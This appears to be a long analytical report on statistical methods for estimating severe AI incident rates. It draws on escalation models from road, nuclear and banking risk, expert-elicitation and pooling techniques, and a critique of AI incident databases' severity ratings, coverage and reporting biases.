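Doubling the average daily traffic on a road raised the expected total number of accidents by about 9%. But doubling the hourly flow just before an accident cut the odds that it was fatal rather than slight by about a third. If both doubled together, there would be more slight accidents and roughly a quarter fewer fatal ones. Congestion also raised the total number of accidents but, on average, lowered the chance that an accident was serious.

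Other circumstances changed the escalation probability without changing the number of accidents. The odds of a fatal rather than a slight outcome were about twice as high when only one vehicle was involved, and 40% lower in rain, perhaps because people drive more slowly. Two roads with the same number of slight accidents can therefore have quite different rates of fatal ones, and some of the reasons can be measured.

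Growing use of AI could similarly change both the number of minor incidents and the proportion that escalates. If most new users ask chatbots for help with routine tasks, minor incidents could multiply while the proportion that escalates falls. If the growth is in agents that control payments or equipment, that proportion could rise.

### What nuclear analysts count as a precursor

Analysts in the American nuclear regulator's precursor programme calculate a separate probability of core damage for each event, such as one in 4,400 for the faulty shutdown at Dresden. A few events can therefore account for most of the total.

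Suppose that 1,000 reactor-years produced 20 precursors like Dresden's and one much worse event with a 5% chance of core damage. The probabilities add up to 0.055, or one core-damage accident in about 18,000 reactor-years, and the worse event accounts for 92% of the total. Doubling the number of lesser precursors would raise this estimate by only 8%, but would nearly double the estimate from a model that only counted precursors.

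This weighting replaces the general assumption that minor and severe accidents share causes. A precursor counts because it is part of a known sequence of events leading to the accident, as a roof fall in a mine is. The drawback is that the analyst has to know that sequence beforehand.

Precursor analysis is also a limited check on nuclear plants' risk models. Both use event trees and separate failure probabilities, so they could agree because they share an error. Raju's more independent test compared the industry's predictions with actual accidents, and the predictions failed.

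### Pooling within a mechanism

Evidence from mines, workplaces and roads suggests that an analyst should link severity tiers within each mechanism, or way in which harm comes about, and let the escalation probability differ between mechanisms. Using one probability for all mechanisms can mislead. Suppose chatbots that give bad advice cause 900 minor incidents a year, of which one in 10,000 would become severe, and agents that take unauthorised actions cause 100, of which one in 100 would. The expected number of severe incidents is 0.09 + 1, or 1.09 a year, so the overall ratio is about one in 920, which fits neither mechanism.

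| Change in minor incidents | Severe incidents predicted from the overall ratio | Severe incidents expected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| Chatbot incidents halve | 0.60 | 1.05 |
| Agent incidents double | 1.20 | 2.09 |

Halving the chatbot incidents looks like a great improvement in safety but barely changes severe harm. If the agent incidents double, the total rises by only 10%, while the severe rate nearly doubles. The overall ratio was exactly right at the start, so checking it against that year's record would have revealed no error.

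Separating mechanisms leaves fewer severe incidents from which to estimate each mechanism's ratio. The Dutch database has 909 deaths, an average of 25 for each type of hazard, and some types had only a handful of victims in 12 years. Partially pooling the escalation probabilities can help, provided the model includes a predictor for known differences in danger, such as that between an agent with access to a power grid and a chatbot that recommends restaurants.

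Deliberate misuse may need its own model, because the people who use AI for petty fraud and those who would attempt a mass killing may be entirely different people. If so, the number of frauds would be almost no evidence about the number of attacks, no matter how many years of data were available.

The useful minor accidents are those that went partway along a known path to severe harm, such as when an agent gained access it should not have had and a person stopped it in time. Records of these accidents need to include which safeguards failed and which one held, as well as a severity score. Few AI accident mechanisms have any severe incidents on record, so experts will have to estimate most of the probabilities that the last safeguard fails.

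## How are expert judgements combined with incident counts?

When an incident record has no events in its most severe tier, experts can estimate three things that the record cannot provide: the rate of severe incidents, the ratio between the rates at two tiers, and the strength of the link between those tiers. Analysts in engineering, banking and medicine have methods for each, and have met the same problems with all of them.

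### A prior from two numbers

Few experts think in gamma distributions, so analysts ask them for quantiles. Suppose an expert believes the rate of catastrophic incidents is as likely to be above 0.01 a year as below it, and has only a 5% chance of exceeding 0.1. Then 0.01 is the median of the expert's prior and 0.1 is its 95th percentile.

Two quantiles determine a gamma distribution's two parameters. There is no simple formula for them, but a numerical search is short because the ratio between the quantiles depends only on the shape a. The 95th percentile is 4.3 times the median when a = 1, 8.4 times when a = 0.5, and ten times, the ratio the expert gave, when a = 0.44. The median then determines b. With a = 0.44 and b = 1 the median is 0.177, so a median of 0.01 requires b = 0.177/0.01, or 17.7 years.

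The expert's opinion therefore carries the same weight as observing 0.44 catastrophes in 17.7 years. The prior mean is 0.025 a year, or one in 40 years, which is well above the median of one in 100 years because the small chance of a very high rate raises the mean.

Ten years without a catastrophe raise b to 27.7 and lower the mean rate to 0.016 a year, or one in 63 years. The mean and every quantile fall by 36%, which is small compared with the tenfold gap between the expert's median and 95th percentile. One catastrophe in those ten years would change the mean more, raising it to one in 19 years.

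An expert who gives the same median but a 95th percentile of 0.03 has a prior equivalent to about 146 years of observation, so ten years without an incident lower its mean by only 6%. Stating the prior in equivalent years shows how confident the expert is. According to Xtalks' *FDA Draft Guidance Sets Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*, the FDA recommends similar measures, such as effective sample size, which expresses a prior's influence as a number of patients.

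The fitted distribution also implies beliefs the expert never stated. It gives a 5% chance that the true rate is below one in 21,000 years, whereas a lognormal distribution with the same median and 95th percentile gives a 5% chance that the rate is below one in 1,000 years. The analyst should tell the expert what the distribution implies and change it if the expert disagrees.

### Judging ratios instead of rates

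Even specialists find it hard to judge the rate of a very rare event. Britain had 79 recorded accidents with explosives between 1950 and 1997. Sixteen happened in storage, and none of those was major. An expert might have little idea how often to expect a major storage accident, yet be fairly sure that one type of explosive is ten times as accident-prone as another.

Quigley, Hardman and colleagues (2010), in *Merging Expert and Empirical Data for Rare Event Frequency Estimation*, cite these figures and propose a method that needs only relative judgements. Experts give each type of event a scaling factor h relative to a common base. The factor multiplies the exposure, and the types then share a gamma distribution as in ordinary partial pooling. The estimated rate for a type with n events in t years is

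h (a + n) / (b + ht)

Suppose that a = 2 and b = 10 years, and that neither of two types of event has occurred in ten years. Without scaling factors, both have an estimated rate of 2/20, or 0.1 a year. If experts judge the second type to be a tenth as frequent as the first, its estimate becomes 0.1 × 2/11, or about 0.018 a year. Ten years of observing the second type now count as one year, so the weight on its own record drops from a half to one eleventh.

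If an expert makes every factor three times too large, the estimates stay the same because the fitted b also triples. Errors that vary from one factor to the next do distort the estimates. If their standard deviation is half their mean, the formulas in the paper imply that b comes out 40% too high in a large pool with a = 0.43, the value for British derailments. The types of event then look more alike than they are, and pooling pulls their estimates too far towards the average.

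Quigley and colleagues simulated five kinds of expert to find out how much bad judgement harms the results. They used pools of 8, 48 and 96 event types, divided equally among true factors of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000.

| Expert | Factors assigned | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Good | All correct | Sampling error only |
| Pessimistic | Nearly all ten times too high | Close to the good expert |
| Optimistic | All above 1 ten times too low | Consistently poor |
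| Partial | Half correct, the rest too high for rare events and too low for frequent ones | Large errors on the wrong half |
| Erratic | Random | Similar to the partial expert |

In the simulation, excessive caution did less damage than undue optimism, and errors in the largest factors mattered most. Both findings depend partly on how the simulation measured error. It fixed b and t at 1 and scored the rescaled rate, (a + n)/(1 + h). For a type of event with a true factor (h) of 1,000, a shape (a) of 10 and 10,000 recorded events (n), the correct rescaled rate is about 10. A factor ten times too low gives 99, while one ten times too high gives 1, so the first error is about ten times the second. When the factor is large, the count far outweighs the prior, so the prior does little to reduce the error.

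To estimate the event's own rate, an analyst multiplies the rescaled rate by h again. This cancels most of this error when the record is long. In the example, the optimistic factor gives a final estimate of 9,911 events instead of 10,000.

This cancellation does not occur in a tier with no events. In the earlier example with no events in ten years, the correct factor of 0.1 gave an estimate of 0.018 a year. A judged factor of 0.01 would give 0.002, which is nine times too low, and a factor of 1 would give 0.1, which is five and a half times too high, so caution here can make the estimate much less accurate. Catastrophic tiers have no events and factors far below 1, a combination the simulation did not cover.

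### Judging the strength of the link

Medical statisticians sometimes ask experts how relevant one set of data is to another, such as whether an old trial's patients resemble a new trial's. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (Morgan, Wason and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 41 publications in which experts judged either a treatment's effect or this kind of similarity. It found no formal framework for eliciting such judgements that was designed for clinical trials. Fourteen of the publications concerned rare diseases, where experts have seen few patients, but nobody had adapted the elicitation methods to that difficulty.

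If the model contains a correlation between minor and severe incident rates, it is easier to ask experts about the rates than about the correlation, because hardly anyone has an intuition about whether a correlation is 0.3 or 0.6. For example, if an AI developer had ten times the typical rate of minor incidents, how many times the typical severe rate would the expert predict? When groups vary equally at both tiers, an answer of three times implies a correlation of log₁₀ 3, or 0.48. An answer of "between one and a half and seven times" implies a range from 0.18 to 0.85. An incident record with seven kinds of harm would do little to narrow that range.

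### Three sources in one estimate

Banks have to hold capital against losses from causes such as fraud and system failures. For any one kind of loss, a bank may have a short record of its own, industry data, and the opinions of its staff. The industry data typically leave out some of the companies that collapsed, which Shevchenko and Wüthrich (2009) call survival bias in *The Structural Modelling of Operational Risk via Bayesian inference*.

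Lambrigger, Shevchenko and Wüthrich (2007), in *The Quantification of Operational Risk using Internal Data, Relevant External Data*, and expert opinions, combine all three sources at once. Industry data supply a gamma prior with shape a and rate b. The bank's own record is a Poisson count of n losses in t years. The new step is to treat an expert's opinion as a noisy measurement of the true rate λ, drawn from a gamma distribution with mean λ and shape ξ. The expert's typical relative error is 1/√ξ. With M experts, the posterior density is proportional to

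λ^ν e^(−ωλ − φ/λ)

where

ν = a − 1 + n − Mξ

ω = b + t

φ = ξ × (sum of the M opinions)

This is a generalised inverse Gaussian distribution. Its peak is at (ν + √(ν² + 4ωφ)) / (2ω), which a spreadsheet can calculate, but calculating its mean requires Bessel functions.

In the paper's example, the industry averages 0.5 losses a year, with a two-thirds chance that a given bank's rate is between 0.25 and 0.75. That gives a = 3.4 and b = 6.8. One expert at the bank estimates its rate at 0.7 with a relative error of 50%, so ξ = 4 and φ = 2.8. The bank's record is 15 years of counts simulated with a true rate of 0.6, with no losses in the first four years and ten in total. The table shows the mean estimates at two points, including for a version in which the expert estimates 0.4 instead.

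| Sources | After four years, no losses | After 15 years, ten losses |
|---|---|---|
| Own record | 0 | 0.67 |
| Own record and industry | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| All three, expert says 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| All three, expert says 0.4 | 0.38 | 0.57 |

After four years, even the overly optimistic expert improves the estimate. After 15 years, the estimate without any expert is the closest to 0.6. Lambrigger and colleagues conclude that their estimator clearly outperforms the others when data are scarce, but one simulated record with fairly good experts is weak evidence for that.

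They also prefer it to a related model for rare, high-impact losses in *A "Toy" Model for Operational Risk Quantification using Credibility Theory*, by Bühlmann, Shevchenko and Wüthrich. They say that model can be too sensitive to experts' scaling factors, but their own is sensitive to ξ. An opinion with shape ξ carries about as much information as ξ observed losses, so the single expert here counts for four losses, and it might take decades to record that many severe AI incidents.

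Such an opinion also loses influence slowly. If no losses ever occur, the estimate from the bank's record and the industry data eventually falls in proportion to 1/t, but with the expert included it falls in proportion to 1/√t. After 100 loss-free years, the estimate in the example would be 0.03 losses a year without the expert and 0.16 with the expert's estimate of 0.7. The difference arises because the model assumes the expert is usually within 50% of the truth, and such an expert would almost never say 0.7 if the rate were 0.03. For severe AI incidents, where an expert could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, ξ should probably be below 1.

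### Merging several experts

Experts on rare risks often disagree by orders of magnitude, and how an analyst combines their answers can matter more than the incident data. The simplest method averages their probability distributions with equal weights. If four experts put the rate of severe incidents at one in 1,000 years and a fifth puts it at one in ten years, the average rate is 0.021 a year, or one in 48 years, and the fifth expert accounts for 96% of it. Updating on ten years without a severe incident would cut that expert's weight from 20% to 8.5% and lower the average rate to one in 106 years.

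Averaging the experts' quantiles is risky because it can hide their disagreement. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives the example of one expert whose 90% range is 0 to 1 and another whose range is 10 to 11. Averaging the ends of the ranges gives 5 to 6, a narrow range that both experts think very unlikely. Averaging the probabilities spreads the result from 0 to 11, which at least shows that the experts disagree.

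Analysts can lose that disagreement at a later stage too. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026), a model of cyber risk, asks each expert for a median and a 90th percentile estimate of a security control's effectiveness, fits a beta distribution to each pair, and averages the distributions. It then passes only the lowest of four averages and medians to the rest of the model. That number is cautious, but it doesn't show how far apart the experts were. The paper also weights experts by their self-rated expertise, though it acknowledges that its arithmetic with those ratings is not strictly valid.

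Roger Cooke's classical model weights experts by their measured performance. Experts give ranges for quantities whose true values the analyst knows or will soon know. An expert's weight is the product of two scores, one for how well the ranges match the true values and one for how narrow the ranges are.

In an early comparison, the method beat equal weighting in 44 of 45 studies, but this was weaker evidence than it seemed. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that the comparison tested the weights on the same questions used to set them, and judged them by the method's own measure of success.

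Cooke and colleagues deal with the first objection by setting the weights on 80% of the questions and testing them on the rest. Performance weighting then outperformed equal weighting in 42 of 49 newer studies, which involved 530 experts, though success was still judged by the method's own measure. Its ranges were narrower, but its average statistical accuracy score was slightly lower, at 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weighting.

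Another of their tests replaces that measure with the distance between each forecast and the true value. The typical error from averaging the experts' medians was 1.46 times the error from averaging their full distributions equally, and 1.65 times the error from weighting the distributions by performance. The error from equal weighting was therefore only about 13% larger than the error from performance weighting, so most of the improvement came from asking experts for their uncertainty and combining their full distributions.

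Weighting experts matters more when some of them are unreliable. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's weights to a panel of language models. Equal averaging was competitive when all the models were strong, but became fragile when the panel included unreliable ones.

Test questions for experts on severe AI incidents are hard to find. Nobody knows the true rate of an event that has not happened, so the questions would have to concern minor incidents or related subjects. An expert who predicts chatbot complaints well may be no better than others at predicting attacks on power grids.

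### Experts who think alike

A third method, described by Wilson, Farrow and colleagues (2023) in *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events*, applies partial pooling to the experts and needs no test questions. The analyst groups experts who reason similarly. The model treats each expert's probability as a draw from a distribution for the group, and each group's probability as a draw from a distribution for experts in general. The analyst starts with a prior and treats the experts' opinions as data.

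One example estimates the chance that a pump fails in a flash flood, using synthetic answers based on a real elicitation. Eight experts who reasoned in one way gave probabilities from 0.33 to 0.49, and two who reasoned differently gave 0.09 and 0.11. Averaging all ten answers equally gives 0.35. The hierarchical model gives 0.30 because experts who make the same argument don't provide independent evidence. Weighting the two groups equally would give about 0.26.

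The benefit of extra experts shrinks quickly when their errors are correlated. If the correlation between any two is r, then M experts are equivalent to M/(1 + (M − 1)r) independent ones, so twenty experts with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.9. Lambrigger and colleagues' formula assumes that experts are independent, although they acknowledge that real experts are not. They also suggest estimating ξ from the spread of opinions, which gives experts far too much weight when they share a source. For example, five experts who answer 0.6, 0.65, 0.7, 0.75 and 0.8 would each get a ξ of 78 and together outweigh nearly 400 observed losses.

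Researchers disagree about how strongly experts' errors are correlated. Wilson and colleagues cite two earlier studies, one by Wilson and one by Wilson and Farrow, as showing strong correlations between experts' judgements. Cooke and colleagues cite the same studies for the observation that very few experts have large error correlations between questions.

The two camps also measure performance differently. Wilson and colleagues reanalysed the 45 older studies with the log score, which depends on how much probability a forecast gave to the true value. They found a 0.999 probability that their method scores higher on average than equal weighting, but only a 0.66 probability that it scores higher than Cooke's. They did not sort the experts into groups for this test, so it may understate their method's performance. With few experts, however, the analyst's prior has more influence on the result.

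### Evidence the experts have already seen

Bayes' theorem allows an analyst to use each piece of evidence only once. If experts form their opinion partly from the incident record and the analyst then updates that opinion with the same record, the incidents count twice. Lambrigger and colleagues' formula is valid only if the experts judge the rate independently of the bank's own data, which is hard for people who work there.

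If the expert who gave a median of 0.01 and a 95th percentile of 0.1 already knew that no catastrophe had occurred in the past ten years, the correct estimate is the mean of the expert's distribution, one catastrophe in 40 years. Updating on those ten years again lowers it to one in 63. If the expert had instead already accounted for one catastrophe in that period, a second update would raise the estimate from one in 40 years to one in 19, so double counting one catastrophe changes the estimate more than double counting ten years without one.

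To check that prior, we can work backwards by removing ten years without a catastrophe. This leaves a = 0.44 and b = 7.7, so the expert must have started from a mean rate of one catastrophe every 17 or 18 years. If the expert finds that absurd, they probably did not allow for the quiet years in the way the model assumes. We cannot remove a catastrophe in the same way, because subtracting 1 from a would make it negative.

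Elicitation procedures make overlap likely by design. In the probabilistic Delphi method, which Wilson and colleagues build on, organisers send every expert the same dossier of quantitative evidence. The experts then answer in several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. Morgan and colleagues report that researchers disagree about such dossiers. Some fear that experts who see earlier results will treat the exercise as a test and try to match them. Others think that training reduces bias, and Morgan and colleagues regard it as essential because it makes experts consider all the evidence, not just what they already know.

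An analyst can keep the panel well informed and still use each incident only once by setting a cut-off date. The dossier contains everything up to that date, and the model updates the panel's prior only with later incidents. But AI incident counts are recent and experts follow the news, so very few later incidents may exist when someone needs the estimate.

Severity tiers create a less obvious overlap. An expert may start from hundreds of minor incidents a year, assume that perhaps one in 10,000 could become catastrophic, and conclude that the catastrophic rate is a few per century. If the analyst combines this estimate with an escalation chain that starts from the same minor incidents, the two results will agree closely and seem to confirm each other. The analyst has the best chance of catching this by asking experts for their reasons, as the Delphi method does.

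### When the prior decides the answer

Quigley and colleagues object to fully Bayesian estimates of rare events because the subjective prior will "largely determine the outcome" when there are few data. The example supports their objection, since the expert's opinion accounts for 17.7 of the 27.7 years behind the estimate of one catastrophe in 63 years. If both of the expert's quantiles had been ten times lower, the estimate from the same ten-year record would have been one in 425 years.

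Bayesians can accept all of this without considering it a defect of the method. Ten years without a catastrophe barely distinguish a rate of one per 100 years from one per 1,000, so any estimate that separates them must rely on other information. A neutral prior does not avoid this reliance, because the one with shape 0.5 implies a catastrophe every 20 years, a stronger claim than many experts would make. Even empirical Bayes, which Quigley and colleagues favour, relies on someone's choice of what to pool and, in their version, on experts' scaling factors.

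This is a good reason to state the prior openly, but it doesn't make the expert right. An analyst can publish the equivalent years beside the estimate and repeat the calculation for experts who disagree. If estimates of one in 63 years and one in 425 years lead to the same decision, the experts' disagreement doesn't need to be resolved. If the estimates fall on opposite sides of a regulator's threshold, the decision depends on which expert to believe, and the analyst should not present it as settled by the incident count.

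The prior's influence also declines as exposure grows, which for AI could happen quickly. Suppose the expert gives a rate per unit of use, with this year's use as one unit, so that the prior carries as much weight as 17.7 units of observed use. If use kept growing by 350% a year, the rate Trout and colleagues found for 2023 to 2025, three years would supply 1 + 4.5 + 20, or about 26 units. The incident data would then carry more weight than the prior, provided the systems in use in the third year still resembled those the expert had in mind.

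## What do AI incident records supply?

Most public counts of AI incidents come from collections of news reports. The AI Incident Database records each "alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system, a definition quoted in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026). The database had reached incident 1,152 by the end of July 2025 (Atherton, *AI Incident Roundup*, 2025) and incident 1,618 a year later (Atherton, *AI Incident Roundup*, 2026).

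The OECD runs a larger monitor that groups news articles about the same event. In September 2026 the monitor (OECD, 2025) listed about 17,000 incidents and hazards, where a hazard is an event that could have led to harm. For *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues screened the monitor's entries for actual harm, merged duplicates and removed incidents already in two other databases, which left 6,129 incidents. The monitor cannot supply counts by severity tier because its severity field gives the type of severity, not the level (*AI Harmonics*, 2025).

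The MIT AI Incident Tracker adds severity levels to the AI Incident Database. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, the tracker covers 1,600 incidents. A language model reads the reports on each incident and rates the harm from negligible to catastrophic. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* lists 13 categories, including physical harm, financial loss and psychological harm, each with five severity levels. The taxonomy leaves out diffuse harms that build up over many events, such as lost jobs.

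### Counts by tier

The table compares three sets of ratings. People rated the overall severity of 100 early entries in the AI Incident Database for *CSETv0*, a classification scheme from CSET. The tracker's ratings for direct financial harm come from *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*. The ratings of autonomous-vehicle incidents come from *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

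| Ratings | Incidents | Lowest level | Levels between | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall severity, rated by people, as listed in 2026 | 100, of which 16 unclear | 46 negligible | 19 minor, 12 moderate, 6 severe | at most 1 critical |
| Direct financial harm, rated by a language model, 10 June 2026 | 1,498 | 1,166 | 322 | 10 |
| Autonomous vehicles, July 2014 to February 2025 | 75 | 33 negligible | 39 minor, 3 substantial | 0 severe |

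Taken literally, the first row means that at least one AI incident in 14 is severe. In Heinrich's triangle, only one workplace accident in 330 caused a major injury. The most likely reason for the difference is that few journalists write about trivial AI failures.

The financial row has a different problem. The tracker's lowest level includes incidents with no reported financial harm, so most of the 1,166 may have had nothing to do with money. If they all count as minor financial incidents, one in 150 reached the top level. If none of them count, the proportion is at least one in 33. To estimate an escalation probability, a modeller must decide which incidents could have escalated, and the ratings don't record that.

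Some categories have almost no incidents above the lowest severity level. An earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* had only one incident rated above negligible for direct environmental damage.

### Levels without distances

The ratings are ordinal, so level 4 is worse than level 3 by an unspecified amount. An escalation chain uses only the order of the levels, but a power law also depends on the distances between them. Suppose one incident in ten escalates at each step. If each level is ten times as harmful as the one below, α is 1, and harm 1,000 times worse than the top level is 1,000 times rarer. If each level is 100 times as harmful, the same counts give an α of 0.5, and the same increase in harm makes an incident only about 32 times rarer.

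Equal levels in different categories may not mean equal harm. Mylius (2025) explains in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* that the tracker's levels give relative severity within a category and that he does not claim they are equivalent across categories. One 2018 incident involving airline passengers and crew is rated 4 for direct physical harm and 1 for privacy. A modeller who uses each incident's highest rating would put it in the same tier as a level-4 privacy breach.

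The highest rating can also understate an incident whose harm falls into several categories. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) applied a five-level scale to mass-produced sexual deepfakes and to psychological harm from chatbots. Both reached level 3 in several categories but level 4 in none, although regulators had treated the harm as severe. Adding up the category ratings would require weights for how much harm each level represents, and it would count some incidents several times.

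### Errors in severity ratings

Of the 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents, 96% are rated negligible or minor, three are rated substantial, and none is rated severe. The three substantial incidents are a navigation app's directions during a wildfire, allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driver assistance, and a Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian. The 75 also include two well-known deaths, one involving a Tesla on Autopilot in 2016 and one involving an Uber test car in 2018, which must therefore be rated negligible or minor.

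This happened because Abraham and colleagues used a field that rates an incident's impact on national security, which they acknowledge is a poor measure of physical harm. The mistake has a large effect at the top of the scale. With the neutral gamma prior of shape 0.5, moving the two deaths to the severe tier would raise that tier's estimated rate fivefold, from 0.5 to 2.5 incidents in the same period.

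Ratings designed to measure harm have errors too. Of the 100 incidents that people rated, eight involved deaths. The scheme defines an incident that kills even a few people as at least severe, but at most seven incidents were rated that high. At least one fatal incident was therefore rated lower or marked unclear, even though two annotators classified every incident independently and others reviewed their work.

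Two experts rated ten incidents in ten categories of harm for the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Their agreement was 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Several language models agreed with the experts' eventual consensus at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other, which is a low standard. Mylius's earlier spot checks suggested that the tracker's severity ratings differed from a human's by one or two levels for about 20% of incidents.

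Such errors do not average out, because there are far more minor incidents to misplace. The expected number of incidents recorded in tier k is

(sum over all tiers j) of N_j × M_jk

where N_j is the true number in tier j and M_jk is the chance that a rater puts a tier-j incident in tier k. Suppose 1,000 incidents are minor and ten are severe. If raters call 2% of the minor ones severe and recognise nine of the ten severe ones, the record will show 29 severe incidents, of which 20 are minor.

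A model could include M and correct for it, and *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* corrects for misclassified incidents. On a five-level scale, however, M has 20 independent values. Ten incidents are far too few to estimate them, especially the small probabilities of mistaking a minor incident for a catastrophe.

### What counts as one incident

A Poisson model treats every incident as one event, but a database entry can describe a single injury or harm to thousands of people. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. It found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The two entries for 2024 each described one person's suicide. Those for 2025 covered an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 conversations,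 because three of them combined multiple conversations, one based on a statement by OpenAI about how many users were affected. The increase from 2024 to 2025 was sixfold in entries but at least 5,000-fold in conversations.

The entries for 2025 also included three safety tests in which researchers deliberately provoked the responses. Tests can reveal how a chatbot fails, but the number of tests depends on how many researchers run them.

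News articles are an even worse unit to count. The 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents generated 565 reports, many of them about the same few crashes. Abraham and colleagues found that the variance of monthly counts was more than 12 times the mean when they used report dates. When they used incident dates, it was only 1.2 times the mean, close to the Poisson value of 1. But using incident dates means waiting for late reports, and the average delay for autonomous vehicles was 170 days.

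### Reporting that differs by tier

Suppose that 100,000 AI incidents stay minor and ten become severe. If a database records 1% of the minor incidents and 90% of the severe ones, it will contain 1,000 minor incidents and nine severe ones. The recorded ratio of severe to minor incidents is then about one to 111, which is 90 times the true ratio of one to 10,000.

This error is harmless in one calculation but very damaging in others. Multiplying the recorded minor count by the recorded ratio gives back the nine severe incidents, only 10% below the true number. But if an AI company applied the public ratio to its own complete logs, which contain 100,000 minor incidents, it would expect 900 severe incidents instead of ten. An analyst who assumed the same ratio of catastrophes to severe incidents would expect 0.081 catastrophes, while the true ratio gives 0.001.

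Nobody knows the reporting rates, but they clearly differ. The pragmatic classification framework warns that databases built from news over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English. Companies do little to fill the gap, as Allmendinger and colleagues found when they studied 1,901 incidents involving companies with US securities filings. The companies had reported fewer than 2% of them.

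Coverage also depends on what database staff look for. Atherton writes that reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election led him to search local news for earlier cases. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added from May to July 2026 concern Kosovo. Without those 15, the increase over the 101 incidents added from August to October 2025 would be 32% instead of 47%. Atherton warns against reading such clusters as measures of frequency.

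The choice of database can also change the mix of harms. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) collected 1,331 incidents in which AI harmed children or put them at risk. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD monitor and 47 from the AI Incident Database, a ratio of 24 to one, although the monitor has only about ten times as many entries overall. Some of the gap may come from how the study handled incidents that appear in both databases.

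Comparing two databases can partly correct for incidents that neither records. Suppose one has 1,000 incidents, another has 400, and they share 200. The first has found half of the incidents in the second. If the two find incidents independently, the first has also found about half of all incidents, so the true total is about 2,000. But both databases rely on the news, so an incident that one misses is more likely to be missing from the other, and the true total is probably higher. Each severity tier would need a separate estimate, and there may be too few severe incidents to make one.

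### Growth in use, reporting or danger

The expected number of recorded incidents is the product of three quantities:

exposure × incidents per unit of exposure × share of incidents recorded

If the incident count doubles, any one of its three factors may have doubled, or all three may have risen by 26%, and the count alone is not enough to tell which happened. According to the pragmatic classification framework, deployment and usage figures for most kinds of AI harm do not exist or are not public.

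Analysts therefore use substitutes, some of them far removed from actual use. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues measured exposure by counting users' bookmarks of eight software projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and halved the weight of each bookmark after two years. This measures interest in the tools, not how many deepfakes people make with them.

Comparing incident counts across years is safer than comparing them across severity tiers, because a reporting rate that stays constant from year to year cancels out. If a database records 1% of minor incidents every year, its count doubles when minor incidents double. The pragmatic classification framework uses year-to-year comparisons to estimate trends in harm and exposure separately, with a range for each. It recommends giving no estimate when experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, as it would for many judgements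 about catastrophic AI incidents.

One forecast, from January 2026, extrapolates the AI Incident Database's yearly totals using Poisson regression, in which the expected count grows by a constant factor each year. The model allows that factor to change in 2021 and gives recent years more weight. A second regression divides the total among seven kinds of risk. The forecast is for six to 11 times as many recorded incidents a year by 2030, which is growth of 43% to 62% a year over five years.

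The forecasters tested the method by fitting it to earlier years and predicting 2022 to 2024. It did much better than a simple extension of the recent average in 2024, when incidents surged, but it did not beat that baseline every year. They then used the errors from this test to set the width of their forecast ranges, so the same three years cannot also show that the ranges are reliable.

The forecast covers recorded incidents and does not model severity or exposure. It would imply six to 11 times as many severe incidents only if the severe share stayed constant, but the mix of incidents is changing. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share due to AI systems' lack of capability or robustness fell. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of reported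 incidents. Even if the escalation probability within each mechanism stayed the same, this shift would change the overall probability.

### What mileage adds for autonomous vehicles

Incident records for self-driving cars are much better. California requires companies that test these cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year. American traffic-safety researchers have a standard severity scale, KABCO, with levels for death, incapacitating injury, lesser injury, possible injury and property damage only. With collision reports, mileage and a severity scale, an analyst can estimate how often cars crash separately from how severe the crashes are.

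In an invented example, company A's cars have 100 collisions in 20 million miles, ten of them with injuries. Company B's cars have eight collisions in one million miles, none with injuries. B has no injuries but a higher collision rate, at eight per million miles compared with A's five. If collisions at both companies are equally likely to injure someone, the pooled probability of injury per collision is 10/108, and the expected injury rate per million miles is 0.74 for B and 0.46 for A. Without mileage, B would look safer on collisions as well as injuries, because it has fewer of both.

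The mandatory reports also show how much news-based data miss. Abraham and colleagues compared the two records from 2019 to early 2025. The AI Incident Database listed at most four autonomous-vehicle incidents a month and none in over half the months, while California recorded up to 22 collisions a month. The correlation between the two series was only 0.12. After Cruise suspended its robotaxis in October 2023, its collisions fell to almost zero, but the database's count rose because of news coverage.

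Dividing a poor incident count by miles driven still gives a poor rate. For December 2020 to November 2024, Abraham and colleagues divided 39 incidents from the database by 23.4 million autonomous miles in California and got 1.67 per million miles. The rate appeared to fall over time, but chance could easily have produced that trend. The full set of incidents also includes the allegations from that period about Tesla's marketing, which involve none of those miles.

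Even good exposure data can establish little about the rate of incidents at a severity level where none have been recorded. If a fleet drove 23.4 million miles without killing anyone, the rule of three could rule out only death rates above one per 7.8 million miles, at 95% confidence.

### Reporting duties and their thresholds

Laws that require companies to report AI incidents could provide more complete counts, but so far they apply to few companies. The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for those systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). The reporting duty now in force requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to report to the EU's AI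 Office.

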